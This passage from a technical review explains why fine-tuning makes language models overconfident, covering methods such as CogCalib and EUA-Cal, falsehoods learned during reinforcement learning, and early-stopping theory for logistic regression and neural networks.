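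### Correcting for known data with CogCalib

Removing known data is not a reliable fix. Deleting a quarter of it improved calibration on one question set and worsened it on another. Wang, Shi and colleagues instead keep all the data and restrain confidence only on the known part. Their method, CogCalib, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + I\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cal}}$$

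where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is a penalty on high confidence and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The switch $I$ is 1 if the model's loss on the example is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. As training goes on, the method updates the threshold by checking which value best separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

One version uses label smoothing as the penalty, which trains toward a probability somewhat below 100% for the right answer. For Llama 3 8B, it compares with ordinary fine-tuning and temperature scaling as follows:

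| Question set | ECE, ordinary | ECE, one temperature | ECE, CogCalib | Accuracy, ordinary and CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 84.8%, 85.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.048 | 81.4%, 81.6% |
| WinoGrande, small | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.089 | 78.0%, 80.1% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.041 | 84.5%, 84.5% |
| BoolQ | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.020 | 90.1%, 90.2% |

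A penalty on confidence would lower ECE in any overconfident model, whatever the cause. Varying which examples get the penalty is a better test of the explanation. CogCalib achieved better accuracy and calibration than applying the penalty to all examples or to a random selection of the same size. That supports the idea that the examples a model has already mastered drive the overconfidence. But Wang, Shi and colleagues do not report CogCalib's effect on AUROC, so it may only have corrected the level of confidence.

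### Wrong answers from new facts

An earlier and better-known result seems to blame the opposite kind of data. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, devised the sorting method that Wang, Shi and colleagues later used. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on simple factual questions, varying the share of new facts. The model learned new facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, it got more test questions wrong. A linear formula described the results well:

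$$\text{test accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,f_{\mathrm{known}} - 8.3\,f_{\mathrm{new}}$$

Here $f_{\mathrm{known}}$ and $f_{\mathrm{new}}$ are the known and new examples that the model has fitted, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the data is new, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% when the model has fitted all the known examples and none of the new ones, and 36.4% when it has fitted everything.

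*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in newer models and looked for its mechanism. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. It did not fall when the training set contained only known facts.

They then trained models on invented facts. After a model learned that a made-up place called Bergadena is in Greece, it began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the made-up entities had random codes for names, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. This is evidence against the idea that learning unfamiliar answers merely teaches a model to guess, because that habit should form regardless of the names. The cause seems to be interference between entities that the model represents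 in similar ways.

The two findings can both hold, because one concerns how often the model is wrong and the other how confident it is:

| Training data | Accuracy on test facts, early stopping and after 50 epochs (Gekhman and colleagues) | Confidence during training (Wang, Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Known only | 40.5%, 40.0% | Keeps rising after accuracy levels off |
| New only | 37.5%, 25.8% | Rises along with accuracy |

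The tasks also differ. Learning an isolated fact doesn't help a model with other facts, but training on new science questions can help it answer later ones. A developer who wants to add facts therefore can't safely assume that new data will improve calibration. A long run on mixed data could produce extra errors from the new facts and overconfidence from the known ones.

Neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Kaplan and colleagues measured how confident the model was in its new errors. Someone could do this by comparing the model's confidence in its original correct answers with its confidence in the wrong answers that replaced them. If its confidence in the wrong answer about Milan is as high as it was in the right one, training on new facts damages the error signal as well as accuracy.

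### Falsehoods that a model learns from itself

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning behind those answers. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models memorize these statements.

They trained six models from the Qwen3 and Olmo families with GRPO, on trivia questions and on questions about stories and articles. For each training question, they picked a response with the right final answer and had GPT-4.1-mini find a false statement in its reasoning. They turned the statement into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one of four options, and put it to checkpoints from before and after the model had trained on that response. The memorization score for a falsehood $h$ is

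$$m(h) = \overline{a}_{\mathrm{after}}(h) - a_{\mathrm{before}}(h)$$

where $a_{\mathrm{before}}$ is 1 if the last checkpoint before that training step chose the falsehood and 0 if it did not, and $\overline{a}_{\mathrm{after}}$ is the average over later checkpoints.

For comparison, they collected falsehoods from responses to questions the models never trained on. Recall of the rewarded falsehoods rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, and recall of the comparison falsehoods rose by 0.17. The gap appeared in every model on both question sets. Recall of falsehoods from responses with wrong final answers mostly stayed level or fell, as one would expect if the reward causes the increase.

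On trivia questions, models learned false statements they retracted later in the same response almost exactly as well as those they did not retract. Memorization was stronger on harder questions. GRPO may explain this, because it reinforces a right answer about seven times as strongly when it is the only right one of eight answers as when seven of the eight are right.

The effect on abstention is the most relevant to the error signal. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one option with "None of the above", models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after training on the falsehood. For falsehoods from questions outside the training set, how often they chose it hardly changed on average. In 39 of 200 trivia questions checked by hand, the true answer happened to be among the options. On those 39, the models chose the truth 27 times before training and 15 after, and the falsehood 8 times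 before and 14 after.

Models still recalled the falsehoods after a second epoch of training, and a small KL penalty reduced the effect by only about half a point. Over the same two epochs, test accuracy rose by about nine points on the stories and three on trivia, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The experiment does not show how often these falsehoods appear in ordinary answers. Choosing a statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, and models often picked their own falsehoods even before training on them. Atmakuru and Goyal also did not measure calibration or AUROC. But if a model comes to repeat a falsehood on every run, comparing samples will no longer reveal the error.

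### Weighing the other explanations

The comparison with untrained questions makes this the clearest evidence of memorization. If training had just enlarged the logits everywhere, the probability of the other falsehoods should have risen by a comparable amount, but it did not.

In supervised fine-tuning, the two explanations are harder to separate, partly because further training on examples the model already fits also enlarges the logits. The practical question is whether one temperature can undo that growth. Wang, Shi and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B would suggest that the growth was uneven, since a single temperature removed only 12% to 25% of ECE, but their temperature results may not be reliable. For Qwen2.5-7B, they list different accuracies before and after temperature scaling on four of five question sets, although dividing all the logits by one number cannot change which answer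 is most likely. *Confident in a Confidence Score* also offers little support for uneven growth, since the link it found between confidence and similarity to the training data did not strengthen steadily over the epochs.

A change in answer style is a weaker explanation for damage late in training. Kaplan and colleagues found that models learned the question-and-answer format within one or two epochs, whereas Ruan and colleagues saw expected calibration error (ECE) rise between epochs 3 and 10. Style can't be ruled out, because the solutions from Ruan and colleagues' model also became less varied in wording over those epochs.

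Style could matter more in a comparison between a base model and a chat model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat template is not the main cause of the gap between the two, but the template is only one part of a model's style.

### A diagnostic for a training run

A developer can test these explanations on a small scale. The first step, before any fine-tuning, is to sort the data into what the original model already knows and what is new to it. Sampling 170 answers per question takes a lot of compute, and measuring the model's loss on the correct answer takes less. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' experiments, sorting by loss was about 99% accurate for multiple-choice questions and about 84% for free-text questions. For free text, it worked much better after a short period of training on the answer format, because an unfamiliar style can otherwise raise the loss even when the model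 knows the answer.

The next step is to fine-tune on equal amounts of known data, new data and a random mixture, and to add a run that takes the same number of steps on a random mixture without repeating any example. This last run is the most informative because it separates the effect of repetition from that of training length. None of the fine-tuning experiments above includes such a run.

To test whether memorization is the cause, one can record accuracy, perplexity and ECE on held-out questions at every epoch. For reasoning tasks, one can also measure the perplexity of the final answer separately from that of the whole solution. The epochs to examine are those between the epoch with the best perplexity and the epoch with the best accuracy, which were epochs 2 and 9 respectively in one of Ruan and colleagues' LoRA runs.

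The next step is to fit separate temperatures to an early and a late checkpoint, and compare their ECE on a different set of held-out questions. AUROC on questions graded the same at both checkpoints shows whether confidence has also become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Scoring the same answers with both checkpoints, after the same prompt, checks for a change of style.

| Result | Explanation it favors |
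|---|---|
| Repeated data raises ECE, but the same number of steps on fresh data does not | Memorization |
| Known data raises ECE within the first pass | An effect of sorting the data, which needs no memorization |
| After temperature scaling, the late checkpoint is as well calibrated as the early one | Uniform growth of the logits |
| After temperature scaling, questions similar to the training data remain more overconfident than others | Memorization of particular examples |
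| The damage appears in the first epoch and mostly disappears when both checkpoints score the same answers | A change of answer style |

For reinforcement learning, the equivalent test is to collect false statements from rewarded responses and ask later checkpoints about them, using false statements from questions the model wasn't trained on as a control. Atmakuru and Goyal estimate that building each set of test questions costs about $10 for the stories and $35 for trivia.

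## What the theory of early stopping proves

The fine-tuning experiments only suggest that a model becomes certain of every answer if it keeps training after fitting noisy data, and that stopping at the right time prevents this. For simple classifiers, both claims have been proved. The proofs also help distinguish overconfidence that a single temperature can correct from damage to the ranking of answers, which no temperature can repair. But most of the proofs cover linear models with two possible answers, so applying them to a language model requires further argument.

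### One memorized example

Take a single training example with two options, and let $w$ be the logit of the right option minus that of the wrong one. The model's confidence in the right option is $1/(1+e^{-w})$, and its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-w})$. Gradient descent with very small steps changes $w$ at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{w}}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The right side is 1 minus the confidence, so growth slows as the model becomes more certain, but it never stops. Starting from $w = 0$, the solution satisfies $w + e^w = t + 1$:

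| Training time $t$ | Logit $w$ | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 90% | 0.107 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 99% | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

Contradictory labels would stop the growth. If the same question appears ten times in the training data, eight times with one answer and twice with the other, the rate of growth becomes 0.8 minus the confidence, and the confidence settles at 80%. But if every example has some features of its own, a model with enough parameters can fit each label separately and give the two unusual labels as much confidence as the other eight.

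### From low loss to calibrated probabilities

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study this problem for a linear model. Each input $x$ is a list of numbers from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, and its label $y$ is 1 or −1. The label is random, with

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x^\top w^*}}$$

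for some unknown true weights $w^*$. The model has the same form, so it could match the true probabilities exactly. Wu and colleagues are mainly interested in data with two further properties. The labels are noisy, so even the true weights get a fixed share of them wrong. And the inputs vary in at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so some choice of weights fits every training label, including the noisy ones. Gradient descent starts from zero weights and takes steps of a fixed size.

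They measure calibration error as the average squared gap between the model's probability $p_w(x)$ and the true one:

$$C(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl[p_w(x) - \Pr(y=1 \mid x)\bigr]^2$$

$C$ is stricter than ECE because it compares the probabilities on each input instead of averaging over groups. If a model's stated probability is always 70% when the true chances are 90% on half the questions and 50% on the rest, its ECE is 0 but its $C$ is 0.04. ECE never exceeds $\sqrt{C}$, so a very small $C$ guarantees a low ECE. A very small $C$ also means that the model ranks its answers nearly as well as the true probabilities would.

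Let $L$ be the average cross-entropy loss on new examples, known as the logistic risk, and let $E$ be the error rate. Then

$$E(w) - \min E \;\le\; 2\sqrt{C(w)} \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\bigl(L(w) - \min L\bigr)}$$

The inequality on the right holds because the excess loss, $L(w) - \min L$, equals the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. With two outcomes, this divergence is at least twice the squared gap between the probabilities. The inequality on the left holds because the model picks the less likely answer only where its probability and the true one are on opposite sides of 50%, and picking that answer raises the chance of error by at most twice the gap between them.

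For example, if the excess loss is 0.02, $C$ is at most 0.01, so the typical gap is at most 10 percentage points and the error rate is within 20 points of the best possible. However, a model can have the lowest possible error rate and still be badly calibrated.

### Why a well-chosen stopping time works

Wu and colleagues stop training as soon as the training loss is no higher than the loss of the true weights on the same data. With noisy labels, the true weights' loss is well above zero, and reducing the training loss far below it means fitting noise.

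The reason this works is that the weights stay small. For any comparison weights $u$, step size $\eta$ and training loss $\hat L$, gradient descent satisfies

$$\frac{\|w_t - u\|^2}{2\eta t} + \hat L(w_t) \;\le\; \hat L(u) + \frac{\|u\|^2}{2\eta t}$$

as long as the steps are small enough. Until training stops, $\hat L(w_t)$ is greater than $\hat L(u)$, so $\|w_t - u\|$ can be at most $\|u\|$. The weights are therefore never more than twice as long as $u$. Taking $u$ to be the true weights, the stopped model fits the data at least as well as they do and is at most about twice their length. Among weights this small, training loss is a good guide to loss on new data.

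Wu and colleagues use this to prove that, for every problem of this form, the excess loss goes to zero as the number of examples $n$ grows. By the chain of inequalities, the model's probabilities then approach the true ones and its error rate approaches the best possible. If the true weights have finite length and the variance of the $i$-th feature falls as $1/i^2$, the excess loss shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/3}$, so eight times as much data cuts it to about a quarter.

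Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, had already proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. Their theorem needs no linear or Gaussian assumption and allows any noisy relationship between bounded inputs and labels, but their proof requires a very wide network. If nobody knows in advance how far the weights should move, the required width for an excess loss of $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon^{-40/3}$. For an excess loss of 0.1, that is about 20 trillion hidden units, ignoring constants.

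### What happens without stopping

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, describe the rest of the run. If some choice of weights fits every training label, gradient descent on the logistic loss gives

$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t)$$

where $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that grows much more slowly, if at all. The weights get longer forever, at the same logarithmic pace as in the one-example case. Their direction settles on $\hat w$, the max-margin direction, which keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the boundary between the two answers.

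Wu and colleagues prove that the loss on new data then goes to infinity and that $C$ stays above a positive constant, however much training data there is. Every probability the model assigns tends to 0 or 1, while the true probabilities lie in between. Where the true probability is 80%, for example, the squared gap between the two approaches 0.04 if the model picks the likelier answer and 0.64 if it doesn't. Whenever the model is wrong, its loss grows with its logit.

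The proof works for any final direction, including the direction of the true weights. A model that learned exactly the right direction would end up with infinite loss and poor calibration, only because its weight vector had grown too long.

Soudry and colleagues saw the same kind of growth in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Epoch | Length of the last layer's weights | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
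|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

They advise developers not to stop training just because validation loss is rising, since the model may still be improving. This advice is mostly compatible with Wu and colleagues' seemingly opposite recommendation once the length of the weights is considered separately from their direction.

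### Size and direction

A linear model's logit is $w^\top x$, so doubling $w$ doubles every logit, and a temperature of 2 reverses that exactly. Changing the direction of $w$ can reorder the logits, which no temperature can undo, because temperature divides every logit by the same positive number. For example, suppose two inputs are $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$, where the second number is an irrelevant detail. With weights $(1, 0.1)$, their logits are 2 and 1.3, and with weights $(2, 0.2)$, they are 4 and 2.6. With weights $(1, 0.5)$, which give the irrelevant detail more influence, the logits are 2 and 2.5, so the second input now has the higher logit.

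Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, work this out for two equally common classes whose inputs form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. The size of the weights, $\|w\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$, sets how confident the model is. Its skill depends only on how well the weights line up with the ideal ones:

$$a_w = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w^*}{\|w\|_\Sigma}$$

The error rate is $\Phi(-a_w/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the model is perfectly calibrated when its size equals $a_w$. Working out the other measures for this model gives:

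| Size | Alignment $a_w$ | Accuracy | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 84% | 84% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 84% | 92% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 69% | 88% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 69% | 0.66 |

If only the size has doubled, from 2 to 4, a temperature of 2 fully reverses the change, lowering average confidence from 92% to 84%. If the alignment has also fallen to 1, a temperature of 4 makes confidence match the new accuracy of 69%, but AUROC stays at 0.66, down from 0.80.

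The theorem about training to convergence concerns the size of the weights. The guarantee for early stopping covers both their size and their direction, because $C$ can approach zero only if both are right. In Soudry and colleagues' network, the weights kept growing while the error rate fell, so training may have improved their direction even as it made their size worse.

The best time to stop training may therefore differ for size and direction. Berta and colleagues varied the strength of regularization in logistic regression, as a stand-in for training time, and found that calibration and class separation peaked at different strengths. Calibration usually peaked first when most features were about equally informative, while separation did when only a few were informative.

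Temperature scaling restores perfect calibration only under the Gaussian assumption. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) examines more general models that fit every training label even though the classes overlap. These models gave nearly every prediction a confidence close to 1, so temperature scaling alone could be insufficient, because it had to push all the predictions toward random guessing.

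### When fitting noise changes the direction

Noise can also reduce accuracy. Suppose there is one input feature, and the likelier label is the same everywhere and has a probability of 80%. Two neighboring training examples both have the unlikely label 4% of the time. A classifier that fits every training label, and predicts the same label between neighbors that share it, predicts the unlikely label everywhere between those two. It is wrong 80% of the time there instead of 20%, which adds at least 2.4 percentage points to its overall error rate. More data doesn't help, because the share of such pairs stays the same. Ji and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single feature. They don't show that neural networks need early stopping, and with more features, fitting noise can be much less harmful.

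Wu and colleagues prove a result for many features. They assume that the signal lies in a small number of directions and that the number of dimensions is roughly $n \ln n$. Then every set of weights that fits all the training labels, whatever method found it, has an error rate above the best possible by at least a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\ln n}}$$

Halving this requires quadrupling $\ln n$, so a developer with 1,000 examples would need a trillion. With early stopping, an excess loss that shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$ guarantees an excess error rate that shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/3}$, so eight times as many examples are enough to halve the bound on the excess error rate. Wu and colleagues report this gap between exponential and polynomial sample sizes.

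The error rate depends on the direction of the weights and not their size, so this theorem still applies after temperature scaling. If a model's error rate is 10 points above the best possible, the chain of inequalities implies that its $C$ is at least 0.0025 at every temperature. The theorem doesn't cover AUROC, but in a linear model the ranking of answers also depends only on direction, so weights that are misaligned enough to reduce accuracy will probably weaken the ranking as well.

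*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) extends the comparison to two Gaussian clouds in which each label has a fixed chance of being flipped, and it drops the requirement that the signal lie in a few directions. With $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is much larger than $n$, any classifier that fits all the labels has an excess error at least on the order of $n/d$. When $d \approx n \ln n$, this lower bound is on the order of $1/\ln n$, so halving it requires squaring the number of examples.

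They also prove that when the variances of the features fall off quickly enough, no method can beat early stopping in this setting by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For example, if the variance of the $i$th feature falls as $1/i^2$, the excess error of early stopping shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. In their simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 dimensions and 10% of labels flipped, the excess error first fell during training and then rose as the model approached a perfect fit.

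This result also concerns direction and doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities. When 10% of labels are flipped, the true probability of a label always lies between 10% and 90%, but a linear model's confidence approaches 100% far from the decision boundary. The early-stopped model can therefore choose the right answers and rank them in nearly the right order, and still have confidence levels that no single temperature fully corrects.

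### Early stopping compared with L2 regularization

If early stopping works by keeping the weights small, penalizing their size directly should have a similar effect. L2 regularization does this by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the training loss. Wu and colleagues compare the weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ to the weights that minimize the penalized loss at $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. For any smooth convex loss, the angle between the two weight vectors is at most 45 degrees, and the early-stopped vector is between 0.59 and 3.4 times as long as the regularized one.

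In the one-example case, stopping at $t = 100$ gives a logit of 4.57 and a confidence of 99%. The matching penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$, gives a logit of 3.36 and a confidence of 97%, and training longer doesn't increase either.

A temperature can make up for the difference in length between the two sets of weights. But their directions can also differ by up to 45 degrees, which is easily enough for the two methods to rank answers differently. When the data are separable, the directions converge late in training, but the weights themselves may not. The distance between them shrinks to zero under a common condition on the training data, but Wu and colleagues also construct a dataset of two examples for which it grows without limit.

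The guarantees for early stopping also apply to L2 regularization with little change. They come from limiting the model's weights, and stopping early is just one way to do that.

### How well the theory fits language models

A developer can't use the stopping times in these proofs directly, because they depend on the true weights, which training is supposed to find. Wu and colleagues' rule requires the training loss of the true weights, and Buna and colleagues stop when the weights are four times as long as the true ones. In practice, a developer has to estimate when to stop from held-out data.

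The theory mostly doesn't cover single-pass pretraining. The model sees most of its text only once, so it never fits every training label, and the usual argument that next-token prediction leads to calibration applies instead.

Repeated text need not make a model certain of the next token either. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) studies contexts that occur many times in the training data with different next tokens. The model is a linear output layer on top of fixed representations, with enough dimensions to match the data. If "C" follows a context 60% of the time and "D" 40%, the gap between their logits converges to $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ under gradient descent. The weights still grow forever, but only in directions that separate the tokens that followed the context from those that never did. The combined probability of "C" and "D"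 therefore approaches 100%, with 60% on "C" and 40% on "D".

Fine-tuning for many epochs is closer to the case of one memorized example. A question in a fine-tuning set usually comes with a single answer, and each epoch repeats the same pair, so nothing in the data stops the logit from growing. Soudry and colleagues prove for linear models that this growth also occurs with more than two options. Their result about the final direction of the weights is less general, because they show that Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, can settle on a different direction.

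The theorems about size therefore fit fine-tuning better than those about direction. Wu and colleagues' lower bound on the error rate assumes about 43,000 dimensions for a dataset of 5,000 examples, if we ignore constants. A model with 8 billion parameters is far outside that range. If every parameter counted as a dimension, Buna and colleagues' bound of $n/d$ would be less than one in a million, which rules out almost nothing. The number of dimensions that matter in fine-tuning is surely smaller, but nobody knows by how much. The experiments on fine-tuning epochs agree with this pattern, since ECE rose more consistently than ranking worsened.

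The theorems apply more closely to linear probes, which are linear models with two outcomes that developers often train with the same logistic loss. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a probe trained on 1,000 labeled answers can almost certainly fit every label, including any grading mistakes. Without regularization or early stopping, the probe's confidence would drift toward 0% or 100%. Its ranking of answers might also get worse, although real activations aren't Gaussian and the true relationship may not be linear.

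### Starting from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning also differs from these settings in where it starts. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, set out to explain why a few epochs are usually enough when the model has already been pretrained. For a transformer with sufficiently wide layers, they show that fine-tuning changes the output almost linearly:

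$$f_{\mathrm{FT}} \approx f_{\mathrm{PT}} + \Delta\theta\,\nabla f_{\mathrm{PT}}$$

Here $f_{\mathrm{PT}}$ is the pretrained model, $f_{\mathrm{FT}}$ is the fine-tuned model and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights. An existing theory of early stopping for regression then applies. At the best stopping time, the average squared distance between the model's output and the target function is at most on the order of $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of fine-tuning examples.

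Two parts of the bound favor short training. First, if the pretrained model is already close to the target, few updates are enough. Second, the linear approximation gets worse as the weights move, which adds an error term that grows with training time. The second part is weaker evidence about real models, because a growing error term in an upper bound doesn't show that the actual error grows.

Sun and Raskutti's experiments with GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older open language model, test a different prediction about which tasks need the most data. In the theory, the error falls faster on tasks where certain eigenvalues, computed from the pretrained model's gradients, decay faster. The order matched the prediction among three regression tasks and among three classification tasks. But the estimated decay rates were so similar that the predicted error ranges only from about $N^{-0.51}$ to $N^{-0.55}$,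 so other differences between the tasks could easily explain the order. The experiments don't test the theoretical stopping time, because nobody can compute it in practice. Sun and Raskutti instead used held-out data to decide when to stop.

The proof also assumes that pretraining moved the weights very little from their random starting values, which is doubtful for a model trained on a vast amount of text. It covers squared error instead of cross-entropy. For outcomes coded as 0 or 1, the target function is the true probability, so the squared distance in the bound is the same quantity as Wu and colleagues' $C$. But squared error on an outcome of 1 is lowest when the output is exactly 1, so training does not keep pushing the output higher. The framework can help explain why short fine-tuning is enough, but it leaves out the unbounded growth in logits that makes long fine-tuning risky for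 calibration.

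## Choosing when to stop fine-tuning and how to regularize it

The stopping times in the proofs depend on unknown weights, so a developer has to use held-out questions to decide when to stop. The developer also has to choose a measure to watch, decide how much accuracy to give up for better calibration, and either keep an early checkpoint or use it to regularize the rest of the run. Several penalties lower expected calibration error (ECE) with little loss of accuracy. But in image classifiers, some of them also make errors harder to detect, and the main studies of language models didn't test for that.

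### Which held-out measure to watch

The usual rule is to stop when held-out loss stops falling. That loss has two parts, and a temperature can remove one of them. Berta and colleagues separate the parts by fitting a temperature $T$ at every checkpoint:

$$L(f) = \underbrace{L(f) - \min_T L(f_T)}_{\text{removable}} + \underbrace{\min_T L(f_T)}_{\text{left over}}$$

Here $f$ is the checkpoint, $L$ is its held-out loss, and $f_T$ is the same model with its logits divided by $T$. The recommended method is to choose the checkpoint with the lowest leftover loss and then apply its temperature.

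Temperature scaling can change which checkpoint is chosen. In the earlier two-option example, held-out loss rose from 0.603 to 0.667 while accuracy improved, so the usual rule would select the earlier checkpoint. After temperature scaling, the loss is 0.602 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.583 for the later one, so the later one is better.

Berta and colleagues' rule gave image classifiers a lower test loss than the usual rule did, and it did the same on most of the larger tabular datasets they tried. Their results on small or easy datasets were unclear, and they did not test language models.

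Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on a small set of chat conversations. After each epoch, they averaged the weights of all the checkpoints so far and fitted a single temperature to rescale the averaged model's outputs. Between epochs 1 and 2, the plain model's perplexity got worse while that of the averaged, rescaled model improved. In their experiments on images with many wrong labels, predictions on mislabeled training examples changed from one epoch to the next about twice as often as predictions on correctly labeled ones. This suggests that averaging helps by canceling some of what the model has memorized.

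Loss after temperature scaling is the right measure only if the developer will apply the temperature when the model is used. If other people will read the raw probabilities, the raw loss or the Brier score is safer. For free text, loss also depends on wording, so it's better to grade sampled answers and track the Brier score and AUROC of the confidence score that users will rely on. *Confident in a Confidence Score* also advises choosing the patience (the number of epochs without improvement before training stops) with that score in mind.

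ECE is a poor stopping measure when there are few held-out questions, because sampling noise inflates it. ARC-Challenge, a hard school science test, has only 299 validation questions, or an average of about 15 per bin with 20 bins.

The held-out questions should also cover every language the model will be used in. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that instruction tuning worsened calibration in every language tested, even those unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

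### How much accuracy to give up

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* makes the strongest case for stopping early. In both image classifiers and language models, ECE reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy gained little. Two models fine-tuned on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, show how much the trade can vary:

| Model | Accuracy, early and late | ECE, early and late |
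|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.0%, 93.4% | 2.8%, 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 95.3%, 96.7% | 2.4%, 3.1% |

For Llama, the extra training more than doubled ECE and added four correct answers per thousand, a gain that could easily be chance. The early checkpoint is the better choice unless temperature scaling can correct the late one's calibration. For Qwen3, the extra training added 14 correct answers per thousand and barely raised ECE, so the late checkpoint looks better.

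A one-percentage-point reduction in ECE is worth less than the same gain in accuracy, because temperature scaling may remove much of the ECE after training but can't correct wrong answers. It makes sense to rescale all candidate checkpoints before comparing them, and to keep the earlier one if the remaining difference is within the noise.

The best-calibrated checkpoint can come early. For the language models in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, the best checkpoint to use as a reference for later training often came after only 5 to 15 steps. A developer who saves checkpoints only at the end of each epoch could miss it.

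### Using the early model to restrain later training

Instead of releasing the early model, a developer can use it to hold back the later one. The method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, called EUA-Cal, freezes a copy of the early model as an anchor and records its prediction $p^{\mathrm{early}}$ for every training question. Training then runs for its full length with two extra penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{\mathrm{early}}\,\|\,p) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

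The $\alpha$ term penalizes the model for moving away from the anchor's predictions. The $\beta$ term uses a second set of probabilities, $q$, which comes from the anchor's activations. For each answer class $k$, the method averages the activations over all training questions whose right answer is $k$, giving more weight to questions where the anchor gave that answer a high probability. This average is the class prototype. If $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between a question's activations and prototype $k$, then

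$$q_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply similarity turns into confidence. With similarities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 and $\tau = 0.1$, the nearest class gets 81%. A question that lies between prototypes gets a more even spread.

Both penalties pull toward fixed probabilities, so adding them is equivalent to training on a blended target. If $y$ is the usual target, with 100% on the right answer, the new one is

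$$\frac{y + \alpha\, p^{\mathrm{early}} + \beta\, q}{1 + \alpha + \beta}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.2, and $q$ agrees with the anchor. If the anchor gave the right answer a probability of 60%, the new target is 89%. If it gave 95%, the target is 99%. The target in ordinary training is 100% in both cases, whereas this version leaves the model less certain where the anchor was less certain.

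On ARC-Challenge, EUA-Cal cut Llama 3 8B's ECE from 17.24% to 3.60%. Accuracy fell from 81.31% to 80.94%, a loss of about four questions out of 1,172. ECE was 7.47% with only the $\alpha$ penalty and 7.79% with only the $\beta$ penalty. A late anchor with higher validation accuracy left ECE at 9.71%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on using an early anchor.

For this model, the best anchor on ARC-Challenge was the pretrained model. With this anchor, EUA-Cal is a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, like the KL term in RLHF but with the two distributions swapped. This result fits the evidence that pretrained models are often well calibrated.

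EUA-Cal can reduce accuracy more on unfamiliar questions. For a model fine-tuned on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, and tested on ARC-Challenge, ECE was 9.25% with EUA-Cal and 18.25% without it. But accuracy was 77.59% with EUA-Cal and 79.81% without it, a difference of 26 right answers. On questions about everyday common sense, however, EUA-Cal halved ECE and accuracy rose by a percentage point.

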